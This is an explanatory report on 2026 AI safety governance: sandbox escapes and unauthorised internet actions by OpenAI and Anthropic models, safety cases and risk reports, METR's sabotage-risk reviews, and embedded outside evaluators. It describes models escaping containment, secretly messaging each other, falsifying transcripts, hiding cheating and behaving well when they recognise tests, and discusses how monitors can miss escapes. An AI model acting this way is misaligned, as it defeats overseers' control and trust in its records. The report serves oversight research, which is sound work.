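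OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, although *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper, says the existing training already penalised this sort of escape. OpenAI also blocked the gap at two points in its network. On 28 September, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI was weighing that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

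In October, OpenAI announced a ban on internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The ban removes a risk from runs that previously had access, but it would not by itself have prevented the September incident, since that model was already supposed to be offline. The repaired network restrictions and central stop system that OpenAI described in November address that failure more directly.

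### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

In July and August, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity evaluation runs, and found and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test, 北京商报 reports. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

The main difference from OpenAI's case is how the models got out. OpenAI's models defeated controls that were supposed to stop them, whereas Anthropic's "did not technically 'escape' the sandbox", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), because someone had given them internet access by mistake. Anthropic's incidents are therefore less alarming as evidence of what its models can do. But Anthropic's models went on to enter systems that nobody had authorised them to touch, so the incidents are much closer to OpenAI's as evidence of how the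 models behave.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 47,000, but the rate may be higher among runs in which the model could reach an outside system. Most of the runs may have had no outside connection. If, for example, 300 of them had accidental internet access, the rate among those would be 1 in 100.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported similar behaviour in both companies' models. During its tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions that the testers had not approved. OpenAI reported the institute's view that unclear instructions may have contributed in Sol's case, because nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. That counts in the models' favour,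 but users also give unclear instructions, so developers need models that stay within reasonable limits anyway.

Anthropic also paused some of its training, although nothing in its policy required this. It froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and required each team it had moved to security work to meet set criteria before returning to its usual job. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, so that move can't have been purely a response to what it found in the summer.

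Much less can be said about Meta. Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, and The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Both statements would include Meta, but neither gives the number of incidents there, their causes, or whether the company paused anything in response.

### How much the frameworks had to do with the pauses

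Supporters of safety frameworks can point to these events as proof that a company will stop valuable work. OpenAI held back its largest run, abandoned another partway through and delayed a release, and said that the August measures alone had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The September pause is especially notable because it was broad even though the model had only contacted a chatbot. A company that wanted to do the minimum could have fixed the gap and continued its other work.

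Sceptics can reply that the halts in July and September came after models had got out, and that OpenAI decided what to stop and for how long. In September, it said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI also judged whether it had met them. Fortune quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, calling the pauses a good first step and asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing".

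The sceptics are right about most of the stoppages. Only the pause of the Astra work clearly followed the pattern set out in frameworks, in which a developer stops because of a test result, before the model has harmed anyone. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. The other stoppages were responses to events that the Preparedness Framework did not provide for. They show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to stop in the summer of 2026, when the whole industry was under pressure over such incidents, but nothing in the framework would have compelled them to do the same in a quieter year or with a competitor about to overtake them.

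The framework may still have had an indirect effect. A company that has spent years defining thresholds already has people whose job is to recommend a halt and leaders who have agreed in principle to listen to them. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered, because Anthropic also paused some training under a policy that required much less of it.

### Incidents that nobody detects

All of this evidence comes from incidents that someone noticed, and several were nearly missed. OpenAI staff saw some of the relevant behaviour in late May without recognising what it meant. Two of the organisations that Claude models entered did not know until Anthropic contacted them. If Anthropic had not searched its old records, those incidents might never have been discovered.

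The number of reported incidents is therefore hard to interpret. If a developer reports nine incidents and its monitors catch 90% of all incidents, it has probably missed one, but if they catch only 10%, it has probably missed about 81. A developer that improves its monitoring will also report more incidents at first, even if its models behave no worse. A developer that does no monitoring can report none. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. That would make the known cases much more informative, but it would not reveal the missed ones.

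Companies also choose when to disclose what they find. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an incident that OpenAI kept quiet while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot reports that an agent got past restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Someone assessing OpenAI's record in early August would not have known about either incident.

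A developer can estimate how many incidents its monitors miss by staging some and counting how many are caught. If staff secretly plant 50 imitation escapes among ordinary training tasks and the monitors flag 40, the catch rate is about 80%. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack its barriers, and it could publish a figure like this without revealing how the attacks work. But staff can only stage incidents that they or their models have thought of, so the catch rate for new kinds of behaviour is probably lower.

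## Written safety arguments: risk reports and safety cases

OpenAI had a written safety argument for the run it stopped in September, so once the model reached the internet, anyone who read the argument could see which assumption had failed. That is harder to see from test scores, monitoring records and staff surveys on their own, because a reader can't tell which of them a decision depends on. A safety case connects this evidence in a structured argument that a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting.

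### A safety case for one training run

A safety case starts from a main claim, which its author wants the reader to accept. Sub-claims are narrower claims that, if all true, would make the main claim true. Evidence is something observed or recorded, such as a test result. An assumption is something the argument needs but nobody has established.

Suppose Larkfield wants to continue its reinforcement learning run for three more weeks on a cluster with no internet connection. It claims that there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will get out and damage a real system. (A full case would also cover theft of the weights and misuse by staff.)

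| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to get out | Outside testers looked for a way out for a week and found none | The model is no better at this than the testers |
| If it gets out, monitors will raise an alert | Monitors flagged 40 of 50 escapes that staff had staged | A real escape looks like a staged one |
| After an alert, staff can stop the model in time | All 20 shutdown drills worked within five minutes | Five minutes is too short for serious damage |

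Larkfield's analysts guess that the model has a 0.4% chance of escaping. The monitors missed 10 of 50 staged escapes, or 20%, so if every alert leads to a stop, the chance of damage is 0.4% × 0.2 = 0.08%, just under the limit. The chance stays within the limit as long as the monitors catch at least 75% of escapes. But with only 50 staged escapes, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Larkfield would need to stage about 250 to narrow that range to 75% to 85%.

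The argument depends most on the assumption that monitors would catch real escapes as often as staged ones, and staging more escapes would not strengthen that assumption. If the monitors caught only 20% of real escapes, the risk would be 0.32%, more than three times the limit, but all the evidence in the table would be the same. Catch rates can change that much between models, as they did when OpenAI asked Sol and Astra to hide deliberate errors.

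### The 2024 proposal

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators in several industries had mostly relied on design rules, and a series of accidents led people to ask whether following them made companies think hard enough about what could go wrong. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, because the reader treats the system as unsafe until convinced otherwise.

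*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to use the method for frontier models. Developers would write a safety case before a major decision, an independent party would review it, and the board or a regulator would decide. A safety case covers one model in one setting, whereas a safety framework covers all of a company's models. The safety case also has to justify the framework itself. Even if Larkfield showed that it had followed its own rules exactly, it would still have to explain why the threshold is ten water utilities and why a model that controls nine is safe enough.

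In their illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million years without such an event to show from experience that the risk is below this threshold. The developer therefore has to rely on reasoning, and in the sketch it argues from inability, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer sets red lines for dangerous abilities and presents tests, expert opinions and forecasts to show that the model hasn't crossed them.

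An inability argument works only while the model is weak. For more capable models, a developer would have to argue that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. They also reported little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry. By their account, most practitioners believe safety cases do work, while critics think they create false confidence.

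### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, eight days after the model's escape. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, gives the most detailed account. A safety argument has to cover three technical areas: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, software and people check the training data, and AI agents look for flawed tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. For containment, they secure both the model's restricted environment and the research infrastructure around it, continually test these defences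 by attacking them, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitors have to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, even if this causes some false alarms.

If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This rule would not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged the alert. Under another guideline, which fits that failure better, staff who discover something that could invalidate a safety argument, such as a new security flaw, are supposed to start pausing every run that depends on that argument.

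Under the guidelines, someone from outside the run's team also writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the team has to respond. The argument then goes to several senior leaders, including the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The head of safety could therefore stop a run alone, whereas the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations.

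Three vetoes offer less protection if all three leaders read the same document and want the same result. If each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would spot it, but if they all tend to overlook the same things, that chance could be close to 50%. The dissenting report helps by giving them a second document to read. The guidelines also let internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, see the argument, and give auditors enough access to check it.

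凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for a run would be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety argument and any incident response. This gives them a reason to write a careful argument, but also a reason to prefer that a problem not be classified as an incident. Staff should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went. If the model wrote training data for another model or graded its answers, removing the misaligned model would not undo its influence on the other one.

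After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause in training, for example by repeating part of it without one element to see whether the behaviour still appears. Employees can ask for the original records. OpenAI is to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. The Australian authorities had waited months to hear about the agent on their statistics site. OpenAI is also to publish its findings and planned improvements when the investigation ends.

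In September, OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks. By November, much of the technical part was in use, including the offline training and automatic stops that 日本時事新聞 reported. The status of the dissenting reports, the individual vetoes and the auditors' access is less certain, because the clearest public statement about them dates from September. Safety cases as rigorous as a nuclear operator's remained an aim.

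### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a regular schedule, not before each training run, so it can make large decisions about training between reports. Each report describes the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

Each report has to describe the threat models and how Anthropic chose them, the evidence about what each AI model can do and tends to do, and the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic uses this information to estimate the remaining risk from each threat and overall. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and report any changes to its safeguards and any goals it has missed since the last report.

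Larkfield's safety case fails if the chance of damage is above 1 in 1,000, but Anthropic's policy sets no level of risk at which a risk report fails. The company promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, and it may then conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk. A report can therefore honestly describe an alarming risk and meet every requirement, and the company can still continue training.

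Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to requiring a safety case. The company was to "develop an affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels", according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. The current policy recommends that the whole industry make a similar "strong argument". Anthropic expects to meet that standard for sabotage by its own models but does not guarantee it. It also concedes that without prescribed methods, developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge which arguments are adequate.

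One advantage of the risk report over a safety case for a single run is that it covers all of Anthropic's public models and its most worrying internal ones together, so it can account for dangers that build up across projects. It also doesn't have to reach a favourable conclusion, so there is less reason to stretch the evidence.

Anthropic may redact a report to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. It must note each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust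 can each decide that a report is redacted that heavily.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. This undermines the main reason for using safety cases, which is that they have worked in other industries.

They object most strongly to how late in development the safety argument starts. Published AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of a finished model to judge whether it is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers worked to reduce the chance of harm throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are one step among many. The equivalent for a language model would include removing dangerous material from the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning nobody could read.

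OpenAI's experience in July supports this objection. Some of the warnings were in its training records, and an argument that began with tests of the finished model could easily have left them out. OpenAI's guidelines, published six months after the paper, partly meet the objection by covering training data and tasks. But they apply to reinforcement learning runs, and Feakins and colleagues also criticise splitting a model's life into separate safety cases, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

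Safety engineers also begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong. They then decide how much of each risk is acceptable, choose ways to control it and keep checking whether those controls work. Larkfield's argument did not include a hazard analysis. It covered whether the model could get out, but not whether its copies might pass messages to each other inside the cluster, as OpenAI's agents did before their attack.

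The third omission is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is followed directly by evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it. Larkfield would make the same mistake if it wrote "the model cannot attack a real water utility" and cited the model's score of 9 out of 40. It would also need to explain why failing at simulated utilities means failing at real ones, so that readers can challenge that reasoning.

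The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers choose an engine's parts and know why each one works, while AI developers choose the training data and scoring and then have to find out what the model learned. A record of careful choices is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine, and the safety argument has to rely more on tests. Hazard analysis and explicit reasoning are still worth adopting, and developers could do so now.

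### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Someone whose job is to write the argument that a training run is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. Safety engineers call the result paper safety, a document that exists to approve a decision. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it distorts how people assess evidence. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence, from the start of development, and that the objection applies to the version of safety cases AI researchers have adopted.

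That reply is only partly convincing. Starting early gives a team more chances to find a problem while it is still easy to fix, but a team that wants to finish its run has the same incentive in the first month as in the last. To address this incentive, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It also asks staff to criticize each draft, and its top executives receive that criticism along with the report.

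Some researchers want to go further and review a safety case alongside a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. OpenAI's dissenting report is a modest version of it. The report seems worth trying, since it takes only one person's time and the team has to answer it, but it will work only if that person can criticise a run without fear for their job.

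Two public complaints raise doubts about that. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They said they had been able to disagree openly before the dismissals, which had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute over the dismissals. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. Robinson blamed the culture of moving quickly from launch to launch more than any missing rule. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

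### When the next model behaves differently

A safety argument made during a training run is always about a model that doesn't exist yet. Larkfield tested the current checkpoint, but the risk comes from the checkpoints that training will produce over the next three weeks.

Buhl and colleagues deal with this by giving the safety case an expiry condition. Their sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and for further training up to a set share of the original computing power. If the model exceeds either margin, the developer must write a new case. Larkfield could do something similar by repeating its staged escapes every week with the latest checkpoint and stopping if the monitors' catch rate fell below 75%. This works if the model changes gradually, but it gives little protection against an ability that appears suddenly between two tests or a model that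 behaves well because it recognises the test.

Evidence about a model's surroundings carries over to more capable models better than evidence about the model itself. An unplugged cable stays unplugged however capable the model becomes, and a shutdown system the model can't reach doesn't depend on its cooperation. But a more capable model may find a gap that earlier ones missed. Even if OpenAI's strongest existing models can't break through the company's barriers, the model in training may soon be more capable than any of them.

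The evidence may also become less reliable. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence for models past the automated research threshold, because AI systems may by then be able to manipulate it. OpenAI's agents had already falsified parts of some transcripts in July. OpenAI's guidelines require storing records so that nobody can alter them later, but this solves the problem only if the model couldn't tamper with what the software recorded in the first place.

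A developer can therefore show that a run is acceptably safe if the barriers hold and the coming checkpoints resemble the tested one in a few named ways. An aircraft maker can claim much more, but this conditional argument is still useful because staff can use it to decide what to keep measuring and which runs to stop when a condition fails. When one model found the gap in OpenAI's network restrictions in September, any other OpenAI run that relied on the same restrictions lost part of its safety justification.

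## Reviews by outsiders with access to private evidence

A reader of Larkfield's safety case can spot a missing step in the argument, but can't check whether the 20 shutdown drills took place. An outside reviewer can check this if Larkfield hands over the records and lets the reviewer talk to the staff who ran the drills. AI developers now allow several kinds of inside access, on terms they negotiate separately with each outside organisation.

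| Form of access | Who sets the question | What the outsiders see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Developer and tester agree on a risk, and the tester chooses the method | The model, sometimes in several versions | Often the developer, which summarises the results |
| Review of the company's argument | The company, by writing the argument | The unredacted report, some internal documents and answers to questions | The reviewer, after the company has removed secrets |
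| Independent assessment | The outsider | Internal models and answers to a common set of questions | The outsider, but companies can withhold private information |
| Work inside the company | Usually the company sets the subject and the outsider directs the search | Internal records and tools, and sometimes staff | The outsider, subject to redactions and sometimes delays |

Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test models. METR took no payment for the two studies it did inside companies in the second half of 2026, though both companies gave it free use of their models.

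### Tests shortly before release

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed its testers as the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given testers of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the versions it was considering for release.

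The two government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In November 2024, they published a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier, so the public could not read the results until after the release decision they were meant to inform.

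In other cases, the public depends on the developer's summary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. A government institute can use intelligence that private testers don't have about who might misuse a model. But a test that relies on secret information is even harder for the public to check.

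Testing the final version also comes too late for most of the dangers in this part of a safety framework. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which involved a model at a much earlier stage. The risk also depends on things a tester can't learn from the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and what staff do after an alert. A model that recognises that it is being tested may also behave better than usual, which is why Apollo concluded so little from its three days with Astra.

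### METR's first review of a sabotage report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might sabotage the company or its customers, and asked METR to review it. Anthropic defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this could happen, including poisoning the training data of a future model, hiding a flaw in code for later models to use, and quietly doing poor safety research.

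Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes; it could not reliably hide its reasoning or traces of its actions when it attempted complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the risk report's conclusion and with Anthropic's judgement on all nine routes. It fully agreed with the first of the report's three general claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

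METR's main objection was to how these claims supported one another. The evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals came largely from tests of its behaviour. Those tests are uninformative if the model behaved well only because it recognised them. Anthropic thought that unlikely, because the model would have had to plan the deception without writing any of it down, and it was bad at hiding its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test and behaving well may be a simple task, and that reinforcement learning could have made it a habit that needs no written reasoning.

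Anthropic's training gave some grounds for this worry. Models in reinforcement learning sometimes cheat to get a high score, and Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught. Such penalties could teach a model to stop cheating, but they could also teach it to cheat less visibly. Anthropic argued that its model had learned to stop, because mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning declined at about the same rate as cheating in its code. METR was not convinced, because nobody knows how those two rates would compare in a model that was learning to hide its cheating.

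METR also thought Anthropic had overstated the evidence from exercises in which human and AI investigators had to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The investigators succeeded, but the flaw was broad and easy to trigger, so their success doesn't show that they would find a rare or subtle one.

None of this changed METR's overall judgement, mainly because Opus 4 was too limited to do much to pursue a hidden goal. That argument is reasonable for Opus 4, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

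### What private access added

METR began its review on 20 August. It received the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from behavioural tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out that the model had reached its autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny a list of assumptions, including that the company had never penalised the model for writing down bad intentions.

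That list led to the review's most useful result. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Both the report and the company's monitors relied on the written reasoning, and a model that is penalised for what it writes may learn to write something else. A reader of the public version would not have known to ask about this, and Anthropic might not have looked again without METR's questions.

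METR says an earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic fixed more than the difference between the totals.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge how much it had redacted, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions small and justified. At METR's request, Anthropic added a description of withheld evidence about how much computing had gone into Opus 4, which METR needed for its view of the model's abilities. The public therefore learns that this evidence exists and that METR has read it, but still can't check it.

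The weakest part of the process was METR's ability to check what Anthropic told it. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to METR's list, so Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact others privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is a very small sample. If one in ten of the relevant employees knows that an answer on the list is wrong, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of reaching someone who knows, whereas 20 interviews have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). Volunteers aren't a random sample, and it is hard to say whether relying on them raises or lowers these chances, since the people with complaints may be the most eager to talk or the most afraid to.

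METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication. METR reports that Anthropic changed nothing. METR published its review on 28 October, five months after Anthropic released Opus 4. That was too late to affect the decision it examined, though the review could still improve later reports.

### The second review, on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Opus 4.6 was the first model to qualify, and Anthropic published the public version of its report on 10 February 2026. It did so partly because it no longer wanted to rely only on its increasingly subjective judgement that the model fell short of the AI research threshold.

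METR (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was more critical this time, and found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main doubt was again that the behavioural tests could have missed problems if the model recognised them as tests. There was now some direct evidence that they had missed things, because METR noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and inferred that there might be more.

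In 2025, METR set aside its doubts about the tests largely because the model was weak. This time it relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, as it did when it reviewed the risk from automated research.

METR improved one aspect of its process by publishing separate reviews of two versions of the report, one dated 11 February and one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), has an appendix on how the two reviews differ. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, and recommended that readers rely on the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it.

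If a reviewer publishes only its verdict on the final draft, readers can't tell whether the company reasoned well from the start or needed a lot of correction. A company that needed a lot of correction will probably also make mistakes in the many decisions that nobody reviews.

### One assessment of four companies

A review of a company's report covers only the questions that the company chose to answer. In early 2026, METR tried to avoid this limit by designing its own assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered AI agents that the companies were using internally from 16 February to 16 March, whether or not they planned to sell those models.

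METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR also used its own tests, public documents and the findings of an exercise inside Anthropic in which outsiders had attacked the company's defences.

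METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covered what harmful actions the agents were able to take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

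OpenAI's agents were secretly exchanging messages and reaching the internet by late May. This was close enough to a rogue deployment to make the report look well judged, though it didn't meet METR's definition because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and in response METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. But the companies controlled what private information METR could include, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

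Companies in METR's pilot could also withdraw without readers of the report finding out. Suppose a fifth company, Larkfield, had joined and METR had discovered that half the company's agents were running without a monitor. Larkfield could have withdrawn before approving any disclosure, and the report would have covered the other four companies without mentioning it. Those four stayed to the end, so the report is sound evidence about them, but it is poor evidence about the industry because companies with worse results would have had more reason to leave.

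METR was unusually frank about depending on good relations with the companies. As a reader commented under the summary, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This dependence was one reason METR offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell which of the four had the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

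### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The two companies have kept that promise to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions.

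Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The team has similar daily access but not the same authority, because a bank can't remove its examiners, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR's study of research acceleration, which was still under way when this access began, shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had secured the right to say so and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redacted items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

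### OpenAI's four agreements

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work within the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that develops tools for analysing what happens inside a model as it runs). All four assessments concern models during training and internal use.

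| Outside organisation | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six staff for four months) | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's monitors missed | The first assessment covers only that run |
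| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Several outsiders had never been able to study these questions. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests don't elicit this behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each claim could be an assumption in a safety case for a training run. METR can set its own priorities within the run and search the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The two have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's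 monitors.

But the arrangements fall short of what Sam Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell investigators what they have missed.

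OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of organisations and OpenAI's willingness to act without being forced to, but said that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because although a cautious start is easy to defend, Altman had chosen to describe it as employee-like access two months earlier.

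### What the four can publish, and when

If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days during a training run, Apollo can't publish this on the employee's word. It can ask OpenAI for a formal statement that the account is correct, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an evaluator should want records even without it. But the employee may know about something that left no record, and may be less willing to speak if the company will then be asked to confirm it.

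OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions and limits in public as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right. It can ask OpenAI for more access as the work proceeds, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less.

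The other, more serious restriction is that Transluce can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released, although it will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. The public will therefore learn least about the models that pose the risks before release. A complete, unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee acts on the report, the restriction may do little harm to safety, but outsiders won't know whether the committee acted.

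Disagreements over access or redactions follow a set process. Transluce raises them first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the committee. It can also go to the committee directly. This is better than relying on the goodwill of the team being reviewed, although every step is still within OpenAI.

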